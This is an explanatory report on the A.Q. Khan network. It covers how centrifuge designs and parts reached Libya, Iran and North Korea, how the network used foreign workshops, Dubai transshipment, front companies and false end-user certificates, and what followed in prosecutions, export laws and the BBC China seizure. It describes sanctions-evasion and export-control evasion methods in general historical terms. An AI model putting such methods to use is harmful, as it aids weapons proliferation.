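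The drawings were more complete. Libya handed over two compact discs, one with a full set of L-1 drawings and manuals for assembly and testing, the other with similar data for the L-2. It also handed over a hard drive with a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the supplier country. IAEA experts found that the centrifuge drawings resembled early European designs and shared features with the P-1 and P-2 designs. This fits the account that Khan copied designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

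Copying a disc takes minutes and leaves no trace on the original, so inspectors who collect one copy cannot tell how many others exist. Libya told the IAEA that it had received the weapon documents only on paper. The agency replied that this was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove.

In 2008 the agency reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design information, existed in electronic form. Some members of the network had documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium and on testing weapon components. These documents were more up to date than the 15 pages Iran had received. An Associated Press story in Arab News pointed out that electronic files could give an unlimited number of clients access.

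Swiss investigators found weapon designs among computer files belonging to the Tinner family. In May 2008 President Pascal Couchepin announced that the Swiss government had destroyed the material to keep it out of the wrong hands. Officials later discovered that copies had survived in the federal prosecutor's archive. The government had trouble accounting for every copy of evidence it controlled, and it had no means of tracing any copies that the Tinners or their partners might have passed on.

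### Did Khan act alone?

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and said he had initiated the transfers himself. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. Musharraf said nobody had supervised the nuclear programme's scientists because it had needed "total autonomy" to succeed. An aide to Musharraf said Khan had been given "a complete blank check". This part of the official account is believable, because Pakistan's secret purchases abroad would have been difficult under ordinary auditing. Khan also had a financial motive.

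Musharraf later admitted that suspicions of proliferation had been a critical factor in removing Khan from the laboratory in March 2001. That suggests the government wanted to stop him, but it also means the president suspected him nearly three years before Khan confessed. Deliveries to Libya continued until late 2003.

Several other facts suggest that officials knew what Khan was doing. Military personnel from the laboratory travelled with him to North Korea. Pakistan's export rules of 2000 automatically exempted agencies under the defence ministry, although Lin thinks Khan had so little oversight that he didn't need the exemption. In 1999 the government published an advertisement explaining how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Paul Leventhal, the founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American non-proliferation group, said it "borders on the incredible"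 that the military leadership did not know.

Khan gave conflicting accounts. Before his confession, he had blamed the army. In *A letter written by A Q Khan to his wife*, he wrote that Karamat "took $3 million through me from the N Koreans" and asked him to give them drawings and machines. Karamat said he had known nothing about any nuclear deal and had never visited North Korea. Khan had a reason to distort the truth each time. He wanted the letter to protect him if the government turned on him, and he received a pardon after the confession.

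Outside investigators could do little to test either version, because Pakistan did not let them question Khan. Pakistani intelligence wrote a report on his activities, apparently to give foreign governments instead of an interview. Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) calls the report's many omissions revealing.

The evidence for Pakistani state involvement is strongest for North Korea. Pakistan's government ran the missile trade with North Korea, and Khan could hardly have kept his nuclear dealings there separate from it. Pakistan and Iran are suspected of making a secret agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1986 or 1987, which reportedly included training Iranians in Pakistan. Even if the agreement existed, it would not show that the government approved the sale of centrifuges. The case for official approval is weakest for Libya, where the deal depended more on private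 firms outside Pakistan. But Libya's first centrifuges came from Pakistan, so someone there had to let them leave.

### What the buyers made of it

Libya got little use out of what it bought. Its engineers tested single L-1 centrifuges successfully and began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. In January 2004, inspectors found the L-2 parts still in their boxes. Libya also had no plant of its own to make uranium hexafluoride. It gave up the programme before the network had delivered everything, so nobody can say whether Libya could have made the full set of equipment work, though its limited progress with the simpler L-1 is a reason for doubt.

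Iran was slow too, but it persisted. Until 1993 it had only three researchers working on the P-1, and it did not test the machine successfully until the end of the 1990s, more than ten years after getting its first drawings. It then built a plant at Natanz. In November 2007 the IAEA verified that Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges there, in 18 cascades of 164, and had fed uranium gas into every cascade.

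Iran did not start work on the P-2 drawings until 2002, when it hired a private company to make a modified version. The original design needed maraging steel rotors with bellows, which are hard to manufacture. Iranian engineers replaced them with a single carbon-fibre rotor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2008), an American research group. The new machine, the IR-2, was shorter but spun faster, and could enrich as much uranium as a P-2.

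By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten centrifuge models. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites that month, damaging buildings and machines, but Iran had been designing its own centrifuges for two decades and no longer depended on the network's drawings.

North Korea also built a centrifuge industry. In 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern-looking hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, apparently of the P-2 type. In September 2024 its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges. Outsiders still know little about how many centrifuges the country has or how well they work.

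Iran and North Korea bought much of their equipment themselves on the international market, using methods Khan had developed for Pakistan. In April 2003, for example, German authorities stopped a ship carrying aluminium tubes to North Korea that matched the specifications for P-2 centrifuge casings. Partly because of these purchases, specialists still argue about how much Khan's help mattered. He supplied too few working machines to produce weapons material at any useful rate, and many of the parts he sent Iran were defective. The drawings and sample machines were probably more useful, because engineers with enough time and money could copy and improve them.

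## How did the network make and ship Libya's centrifuges through third countries?

Khan's network ordered most of Libya's centrifuge parts from firms outside Pakistan, and each firm saw only a few of them. This was legal in Malaysia because no law there controlled the parts. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and had controls, but their officials did not notice what local workshops were making. Most of the goods then passed through Dubai, where customs officials asked few questions about cargo bound for other countries.

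### Why the network needed foreign factories

Libya's order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges required about a million parts. Khan had filled earlier orders partly with P-1s that Pakistan had discarded, but Pakistan was still using its P-2s and can't have had many to spare. Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006) that the finished plant could have made about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. Normally, only governments or large companies with government backing build such plants.

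The network chose each workshop for the metals and machines it could handle. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* identifies about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Many smaller firms supplied them with metal, tools and components. The IAEA traced the manufacturing and shipping to 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Liechtenstein.

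Dividing the work also hid its purpose. Some centrifuge parts resemble those used in oil drilling or water treatment, and a machinist who makes one flange doesn't see the machine it fits. Tahir, Khan's partner in Dubai, coordinated the orders and paid the suppliers.

### From aluminium tube to centrifuge casing

The casing is the cylinder that encloses a centrifuge's spinning rotor. Its route to Libya is unusually well documented because Malaysian police investigated the factory that made it and American researchers obtained invoices for the metal.

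Tahir considered making parts in Turkey in 2001, then gave the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff at a factory in Shah Alam. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police, Tahir presented the order as components for the petroleum and gas industry. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million).

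Tahir also sent SCOPE a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, the son of Khan's Swiss supplier Friedrich Tinner. Urs Tinner equipped the factory with computer-controlled machine tools from Britain and France, which he bought through his father and his brother Marco. The police say he was appointed full-time in April 2002, but he was listed as the contact for an aluminium order on a delivery note from November 2001.

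That note appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company, sold the network partly machined aluminium. One delivery note lists a tube 2.3 metres long and 212 millimetres across, which SCOPE would cut into two P-2 casings. Some of the metal came from a Russian company and reached SCOPE in Malaysia through a Swiss broker and Bikar. In March 2002 Bikar asked the broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes delivered were of poor quality. SCOPE had checked them and sent drawings of the faults.

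The sale may not have been entirely legal. The police counted 300 tonnes of aluminium in two common grades that were on no control list, and concluded that the purchase gave no cause for suspicion. But an invoice from June 2002 also includes tubes of a stronger alloy, intended for the P-1 rotors that another Malaysian company near SCOPE made. International dual-use lists cover these tubes, and exporting them usually requires a licence. It is unclear whether any exporter applied for one. An application would have given an official an early chance to ask why a maker of oil-industry parts wanted the tubes.

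SCOPE's records show four consignments to the Aryash Trading Company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police also found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002 for goods addressed to another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. The goods went to a third Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Tinner's instructions. If the date is right, there was a fifth consignment, four months before the first of the others.

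In Dubai, handlers relabelled a shipment as "used machinery" and transferred it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to a press account reposted by OODA Loop, a security news site. After authorities stopped the ship in October 2003, investigators removed five containers of SCOPE's parts. The police list nine types of parts and more than 25,000 pieces, including 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order. The network had changed the shipping papers but left the parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

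### What SCOPE said it knew

SCOPE's managers told the police that they had considered the order legitimate and had not known the parts were for centrifuges or for Libya. The factory had no document showing delivery beyond Dubai.

Tinner took back his drawings whenever the factory finished a component and erased the copies on the factory's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. The staff said none of this had made them suspicious while he was there.

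The police also showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear officials, who said the parts could belong to many kinds of machine. That helps the machinists' case more than the managers', since managers could have asked the customer what the finished product was. Photographs of loose parts are also a poor test. Albright and Hinderstein thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities. But the police had reason to protect the country's reputation, and no court examined the managers' account because Malaysia charged nobody at SCOPE.

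The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the country's atomic energy act did not cover the parts. They also argued, wrongly, that the NPT, which Malaysia had joined, does not control centrifuge equipment. The treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making bomb material. In *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, Blackford (2005) explains that Malaysia had a narrower defence, because the treaty does not list the equipment and Malaysia belonged to neither of the groups that list it.

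Blackford also corrects the police's claim that the Additional Protocol would not have applied to basic components. The protocol gives the IAEA more information and access in countries that accept it. Its list covers the seized parts, so Malaysia would have had to report their export if it had accepted the protocol. But officials can report only the exports they know about. If SCOPE really believed it was making oil-industry parts, it would not have known there was anything to declare. A catch-all control would probably have failed too, because it depends on the exporter's suspicions. An export licence requirement for listed centrifuge parts had a better chance of working, provided customs or licensing staff could recognise them.

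### The other workshops

SCOPE's contract covered only about 15 per cent of the parts for Libya. The table shows the seven main places involved, four of which were NSG members.

| Place | NSG member in 2003 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No | Aluminium parts for P-2s; rotors for P-1s |
| Singapore | No | Partly machined aluminium |
| South Africa | Yes | Pipework to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and remove it |
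| Turkey | Yes | Motors and the electrical equipment to drive them |
| Switzerland | Yes | Valves, motor housings and machine tools |
| Germany | Yes | Vacuum technology |
| Dubai (United Arab Emirates) | No | Storage, repacking and onward shipment |

A single component could pass through several of these places. Bikar in Singapore sold aluminium for motor housings and sent it to a Swiss workshop for machining. The finished housings then went to Turkey, where another part of the network fitted the motors.

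South Africa's and Turkey's membership of the NSG made some of this easier. Other members trusted both countries to control their own exports, so they sent goods there with almost no check on the final use, according to Albright and Hinderstein. In Switzerland, the government had approved sales of enrichment components by a company called VAT because only complete centrifuges were banned, Wagner (2025) recounts in *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*.

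In South Africa the network used Tradefin Engineering, whose owner, Johan Meyer, later admitted knowing that the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned another local firm, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer, were also involved. The pipework was on the NSG's trigger list, and South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol, but South African officials apparently knew nothing about the work until foreign investigators told them. The officials seized eleven containers in September 2004. Blackford thinks the shipment could well have left unnoticed if the network had not already been discovered.

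South Africa did allow Tradefin to export one controlled machine to Dubai, a Spanish-made flow-forming lathe, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes. Inspectors later found it in Libya. The lathe was on the NSG's dual-use list, so Spain and South Africa, both members, had an opportunity to ask about its use. Spain most likely did not approve it for Libya, but neither country tracked it after it left.

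Geiges told the journalist Steve Coll, in an interview the Carnegie Endowment recounts, that two years into the work he realised the customers must be in the Middle East. He justified continuing with his estimate that the centrifuges would yield material for only one bomb a year, so the buyers would need two centuries to catch up with Israel. But he based this estimate on the output of the older P-1 centrifuge, and the P-2 plant Libya had ordered could have made more than ten times as much material.

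The network never solved the problem of supplying the P-2's steel rotor. Tradefin tried to make rotors and failed. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, investigators in 2004 had not identified any other workshop with a contract to make them. Libya had ordered its own machine workshop, called Workshop 1001, which might have had to make whatever the network could not buy.

### Why the goods went through Dubai

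Transshipment means sending goods through an intermediate country, where handlers reload and often relabel them. Dubai encouraged this trade. Its customs agency advertised that traders could move shipments through "without any hassles", as Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project wrote in *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (The New York Times, 2004). In the Jebel Ali free zone, next to the main port, foreigners could own companies outright and move goods in and out duty-free. The Wisconsin Project had documented 264 Iranian firms there.

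A trader in the free zone could set up a company, take delivery in its name and resell the goods abroad. The manufacturer could then say truthfully that it had shipped only to Dubai. Milhollin and Motz called this "automatic deniability", and the Malaysian police used this argument to clear SCOPE.

Routing nuclear goods through Dubai was already an old method when Khan's network used it for Libya. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, writes that equipment from Canada was reportedly going to Pakistan through a Dubai trading company in 1980. Two years later Alfred Hempel sent Chinese heavy water for India and Argentina through Dubai, where somebody changed the labels. The United States therefore had two decades of warning, but the Emirates hosted American troops and bought American fighter aircraft. Milhollin and Motz complained in 2004 that Washington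 was threatening no penalties against Dubai even after Khan's exposure.

Khan's network used several front companies in Dubai, which bought or shipped goods in their own names to hide the real buyer. In February 2004, President George W. Bush said SMB Computers, which Tahir ran, was one of them. It belonged to his family's computer business, so it had ordinary reasons to receive crates and pay foreign suppliers. According to the White House, Tahir arranged for the Malaysian parts to go through Dubai and bought centrifuge parts in Europe for Libya.

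The case against Gulf Technical Industries is harder to judge. The Malaysian police's evidence linking it to SCOPE's parts was a delivery note for goods that went to somebody else. Peter Griffin, a British businessman, is believed to have owned the company before his son Paul took over. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin had drawn up the plans for Workshop 1001, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and twice sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin denies involvement in any weapons programme.

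Before 2004 the Emirates had little clear obligation to examine goods in transit, in Blackford's view, and shipments through the free zone faced few meaningful controls. The goods were falsely relabelled "used machinery", but no licensing officer had to approve the next leg of the journey. A customs officer who opened one box would have found newly machined aluminium parts. Tahir said that even two weeks after the BBC China was stopped, he sent a consignment of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai to Libya without any trouble.

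### How false end-user certificates worked

SCOPE needed no export licence, so a packing list was enough. In countries with export controls, the network used false end-user certificates, which are documents in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Turkish workshops used false certificates to send motors and electrical equipment to Dubai, where the network repackaged them for Libya.

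The certificate named a company in Dubai and an innocent use. The exporter's government could check whether the company existed and whether the stated use was plausible, then approve the sale. Once the goods arrived, the company sent them on under new documents. The exporter had committed an offence if it knew the certificate was false, but if it had been deceived, the person who had lied was abroad, beyond the reach of the courts in the exporter's country.

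A visit to the buyer some months later would probably have exposed many of these sales, because the equipment would no longer have been there. Blackford notes that in 2000 only the United States regularly made such visits for dual-use goods.

Buyers could also lie about the destination to avoid needing a licence. Blackford describes the case of Asher Karni, a trader who allegedly asked a French firm for triggered spark gaps, fast electrical switches that can detonate nuclear weapons. When the firm told him that a sale to Pakistan needed a licence, he approached an American company and claimed the switches were going to South Africa, because sales to that country did not need one. Karni had not applied for a licence in France, so France had no refusal to report to other NSG members. But American authorities were investigating the deal and had the switches disabled before shipment.

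### The prosecutions

Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that the network had more than 50 key people. Courts convicted only a few of them, and most of those served little or no time after sentencing.

The Swiss case lasted longest. In September 2012, Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner admitted to knowingly helping Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003. DW reported that Urs received 50 months in prison and Marco 41, but that both went free because of the time they had already spent in custody. Friedrich, whom the judges considered the ringleader, got a two-year suspended sentence.

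All three Tinners had worked for the CIA, and in June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with one of its front companies. The plea deal between their lawyers and the prosecutors treated this work as a reason for leniency, but the judges thought the family had acted mainly out of fear of the consequences and a need for money. The judges had evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir. They also thought the sentences, at about a fifth of the maximum, were too low, but they accepted the deal because a full trial might have collapsed. The Swiss government had destroyed about 900,000 files under American pressure, and the United States had not given the court legal assistance.

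The same court later acquitted an engineer who had worked with the family. He had appealed against a suspended sentence, and he received 35,000 francs in compensation, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*.

In October 2008, a German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in prison after he admitted illegally exporting vacuum technology. He served two years, including one in Switzerland while awaiting extradition. According to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, the government could not establish that he had knowingly contributed to Libya's weapons programme. Two potential witnesses, Tahir and Wisser, were outside Germany.

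South African prosecutors had a law better suited to the case, a nuclear energy act that requires a licence just to possess equipment like the pipework. This meant they did not have to show that the pipework had left the country. They charged Wisser and Geiges under that act over the pipework, and under the country's non-proliferation act over the lathe. The court imposed sentences of up to 18 years, which the two men served as five-year conditional sentences, mostly under house arrest.

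Malaysia had no comparable law. It held Tahir for four years under an internal security act and never charged him. Nobody prosecuted SCOPE's directors or the head of Bikar Metal Asia. British customs investigated Peter Griffin across a dozen countries, then dropped the case. Dawn reported that he told reporters there was no evidence. A Turkish case was still unfinished in 2012, and Albright and Rietz wrote that few expected it to produce results. Pakistan declared the affair closed in May 2006 without having prosecuted anyone.

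Prosecutors often had to prove what a supplier knew, and the network had given many of its suppliers an innocent explanation. Albright and Rietz believe the Swiss convictions will deter others. That seems optimistic, because the Tinners received millions of francs and left the courtroom free, and most of their partners never stood trial.

### New laws in Malaysia and the Emirates

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports and transshipment of weapons-related goods. That year Malaysia told the UN that its trade controls were primarily "based on economic reasons" and that it needed no help.

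The United Arab Emirates passed a federal export control law in 2007, and Dubai tightened its checks on transshipment under pressure from the United States and others. Traffickers noticeably increased their use of Malaysian ports, according to Lieggi and Sabatini in *Malaysia's Export Control Law*. Iranian buyers in particular used Malaysia to hide the destination from the original supplier. Between August 2008 and early 2010, American prosecutors charged people or won convictions in at least six cases involving US military technology that passed through the country. Dubai's new controls had evidently made a difference, but part of the trade had moved to Malaysia.

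Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, and it took effect the following January. It covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, with prison sentences of at least five years. Its control list follows the European Union's and includes nuclear equipment, and a catch-all rule covers unlisted goods.

Under this act, SCOPE would have needed a permit for centrifuge parts, though its managers would still have had to recognise the parts to know that. The act would have made more difference for Tahir and Tinner, because both knew what the parts were for and Malaysia could have put them on trial for arranging the sale.

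Enforcement has been harder to establish. Lieggi and Sabatini doubted that officials would block valuable high-tech exports without clear proof of a weapons purpose, which they seldom have. According to *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022), a presentation by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), a 2017 amendment allowed the government to settle some cases with offenders for a payment, and the government issued rules for these settlements in 2022. Settlements save the cost of a trial, but traders may come to see them as a business expense.

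*Regulatory Updates* (2025), from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, lists problems that include coordination between agencies, the use of customs data and the loss of expertise when officials rotate to new jobs. The ministry had just reviewed the whole Strategic Trade Act to close gaps in enforcement and planned to bring amendments into force in 2026. Malaysia has also applied the act's catch-all rule to American AI chips, requiring exporters to give 30 days' notice, according to Newswav's *Govt enforces export controls on US-origin AI chips under strategic trade law*.

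## What did the BBC China seizure and the Proliferation Security Initiative achieve?

In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the BBC China, a German-owned ship, diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Eleven weeks later Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. US officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an arrangement President Bush had launched that May to stop weapons-related shipments, but it contributed little to the operation. Libya had been talking to Britain and the United States since March, and the seizure mattered mainly because it gave the two governments proof of an enrichment programme that Libya was still denying.

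### The stop at Taranto

The CIA and Britain's MI6 had informants inside Khan's network, including Urs Tinner, the consultant at the Malaysian factory. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the Libyan case, these sources helped the CIA identify the shipment. Senior US officials said the agencies discovered in late September that the BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts (HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*). *From the Shores of Tripoli* says the Americans tracked the ship for nearly a year. The two accounts can both be right if the Americans were following the ship before they knew it was carrying these parts.

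Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so Bush and the CIA director, George Tenet, approached Pakistan first. On 25 September Tenet met President Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him drawings that Khan had sold. He told Musharraf that Khan was betraying Pakistan, because an accusation of treason would matter more there than one of proliferation. This account comes from *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017). Tobey served on Bush's National Security Council staff.

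By then the ship had loaded in Dubai. The German government agreed to help, and the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg, cooperated. After the ship left the Suez Canal, a US Navy vessel escorted it to Taranto in southern Italy, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). It arrived on 3 or 4 October. By one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The ship then sailed on to Libya.

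John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, did not know about the talks with Libya and wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. Tenet stopped him, and the government confirmed the operation only on 31 December, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

The agencies missed at least one container. In March 2004, P-2 centrifuge parts reached Libya, "having escaped the attention" of the authorities that had seized the ship's cargo, the IAEA said. An expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the parts had been assembled in Turkey and had come through Dubai (Business Recorder). IAEA officials told Arms Control Today that this container had been aboard the BBC China. The authorities could have missed it there if they unloaded only the containers whose numbers were on their list, but a container left on the ship in October should have reached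 Libya within days. The March date fits a later shipment better, perhaps the Turkish equipment that Tahir said he sent two weeks after the seizure.

### How the PSI works

The PSI grew out of a failed interception. In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the So San, a Cambodian-registered freighter, in the Arabian Sea. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005) describes how the boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines under sacks of cement. The Spanish could lawfully board the ship because it was showing no flag. But neither North Korea's sale nor Yemen's purchase broke any law, so the Spanish had no legal ground for keeping the missiles, and the ship delivered them to Yemen.

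Bush announced the PSI in Kraków on 31 May 2003. It has no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. A government joins by endorsing the Statement of Interdiction Principles, a non-binding document that the 11 founding states released that September. Experts from 21 countries plan its activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

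Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's statement of principles, a government agrees not to carry weapons-related cargo to or from states or groups "of proliferation concern". It also agrees to search ships flying its own flag if it reasonably suspects them of carrying such cargo. When another government asks to board one of these ships, it need only "seriously consider" consenting.

All of this relies on powers governments already have. The table summarises the law of the sea as *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters?* (Persbo and Davis, 2004) explains it.

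| Where the ship is | When a coastal state may stop a foreign ship |
|---|---|
| Ports and other internal waters | Whenever its own law allows |
| Territorial sea (up to 12 nautical miles from the coast) | Usually, if its law makes the trade a crime; ships otherwise have a right of innocent passage |
| Contiguous zone (up to 24 miles) | If the cargo breaks its customs law and is going to or coming from its territory |
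| Beyond that, including the high seas | With the consent of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state), or if the ship is stateless |

National law therefore matters as much as naval power. A country that has not made trafficking in weapons-related goods a crime may have to let a suspect ship pass close to its coast. The PSI encourages governments to pass such laws, but no one can compel them to.

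The United States has signed boarding agreements with flag states to get consent faster for searches on the high seas. Either country can ask the other to confirm that a suspect ship is on its register, and then to allow the ship to be searched and, if necessary, detained. The first agreements, in 2004, were with Liberia and Panama, which register more foreign ships than any other countries, so a few agreements can cover much of the world's merchant fleet. The United States had signed 11 by May 2010, according to the chronology in NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*.

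Members also hold joint exercises. In a 2009 exercise off Singapore, about 2,000 people with 18 ships and eight aircraft practised stopping a merchant ship and diverting it to port, where civilian officials searched it. In June 2026 more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo and worked through scenarios that included what to do with seized cargo (INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026)). The exercises are useful because officials learn whom to call. Tobey writes that before the PSI, American officials often tracked a shipment but could not stop it because the goods moved faster than the diplomacy.

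### Who belongs, and what consent rules out

By June 2026, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative's principles. They include two places Khan's network had relied on, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia joined in 2014, and the Emirates co-hosted an exercise in 2013.

China, India, Pakistan and Indonesia are the most notable absentees from the PSI. Indonesia, whose waters include major shipping straits, turned down an American request in 2006, arguing that the PSI violates the law of the sea. China stayed away from a 2007 exercise, reportedly to avoid antagonising North Korea. India and Pakistan sent observers to the Singapore exercise but did not join. NTI's list of countries that joined up to 2024 includes none of the four.

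The PSI's main weakness is that a state smuggling goods on its own ships can refuse to let a foreign navy board them on the high seas, as North Korea and Iran very likely would. *Maritime Interdiction Operations* points out that a 2005 treaty protocol against carrying weapons of mass destruction by sea has the same weakness, as do the UN Security Council's resolutions on Iranian nuclear goods. A PSI member can still search a ship that stops at one of its ports along the way, so smugglers with their own ships will try to sail direct.

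Lawyers still disagree about how far the consent rule extends. In January 2026 the United States boarded an oil tanker in the North Atlantic that was allegedly flying the Russian flag. RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* treats the boarding as an apparent breach of the law. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent with International Law* defends such boardings where a ship is stateless or its flag state consents. The case did not involve nuclear goods, but the same rule protects ships that carry them.

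### Was the seizure a PSI success?

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the Libyan shipment. Bolton and other officials repeatedly made the same claim. The claim was hard to check because governments would not discuss the operation. When a British MP asked what part British officials had played, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, replied that Britain was an active PSI participant and withheld further details (Hansard (2004)).

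Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005) quotes John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time of the seizure. Wolf called the operation "separate" from the PSI and said it came from earlier efforts to uncover Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with it said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". Boese wrote for the journal of the Arms Control Association, which was often critical of the administration, but his sources were officials with direct knowledge of the operation. Tenet later agreed, writing that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with" the PSI.

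Rice also changed her wording. In late May 2005 she was still calling the seizure a PSI success, and wrongly said the cargo came from North Korea. A few days later she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action", as Kerr (2005) noted in *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills*.

Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, disagrees, calling the PSI "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped anyway, but that stopping it was easier because Germany and Italy had both signed up to the PSI's principles.

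Tobey is probably right, so the PSI deserves a small share of the credit. The intelligence came from informants the agencies had recruited before the PSI existed. The owner cooperated, and Italy needed no new authority to inspect a ship in its own port. Germany had also stopped the aluminium tubes bound for North Korea a month before Bush's announcement. The PSI's principles were only a month old when the BBC China sailed, though they may have shortened the discussions with Berlin and Rome.

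Officials described only the BBC China seizure in any detail, so the rest of the PSI's record is difficult to judge. Rice said in 2005 that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but declined to say much about them.

### Did the seizure make Libya give up?

Libya made the first approach in March 2003, just before the Iraq war began. Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. Kappes and a British colleague met Libyan officials in April, May and August, and Qaddafi in September.

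These meetings achieved little. Kusa admitted in April that Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed, but the Libyans would not agree to verification. In September Qaddafi angrily denied having banned weapons. He conceded that technical experts might make "visits", but nobody set a date.

On 7 October Mark Allen of MI6 told Kusa about the containers. The Libyans replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The Libyans had not agreed to a visit by American and British experts in the previous six months, but the first one began 12 days after Allen spoke to Kusa. This timing is the best evidence that the seizure changed Libya's conduct.

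During that visit, however, the Libyans gave information about missiles and chemical weapons but went on hiding much of the nuclear programme. On 20 November Kappes gave Kusa a recording, made in February 2002, of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear programme. The Libyans did not admit to seeking nuclear weapons or produce the bomb design until the second visit, in early December. The recording therefore deserves some of the credit that officials gave to the seizure of the ship.

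Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney gave the invasion of Iraq much of the credit for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that threats alone cannot explain the decision, because Libya ordered its enrichment plant after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American threats had become more believable. In its account, Qaddafi mainly feared that the United States would use a confession as a pretext to attack him. The capture of Saddam Hussein in mid-December made him hesitate again, until the British prime minister, Tony Blair, reassured him by telephone. *From the Shores of Tripoli* attributes more influence to the war at first, but concludes that Qaddafi lost interest as American forces got into difficulty in Iraq, and that the seizure revived the talks.

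If Qaddafi feared a trap, the secrecy Tenet imposed mattered as much as the seizure. Saif al-Islam later said this discretion had convinced his father that the two governments were acting in good faith. Saif had a motive to describe his father as reassured rather than cornered, but his explanation fits the order of events. Bolton's press conference, which would have publicised the PSI, might well have ended the talks.

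Libya already had reasons to negotiate before the seizure. Sanctions had kept out the investment its oil industry needed, and in 2003 the country produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. The seizure made it much harder to reach a settlement that left out the centrifuges. Without it, Qaddafi might have offered to give up his chemical weapons and missiles and kept quiet about enrichment.

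On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up all its banned programmes. The equipment removed over the next three months included 38 tons of maraging steel, the alloy used for P-2 rotors. But Libya had held back some chemical weapons, and after Qaddafi's fall in 2011 the interim government found several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard agent.

Bush and Blair had hoped that other governments would follow Libya's example. Any government weighing a similar bargain now has to consider what happened to Libya afterwards. Britain promised in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 it joined the United States in the military intervention that helped to topple Qaddafi.

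### Watch the network or stop it?

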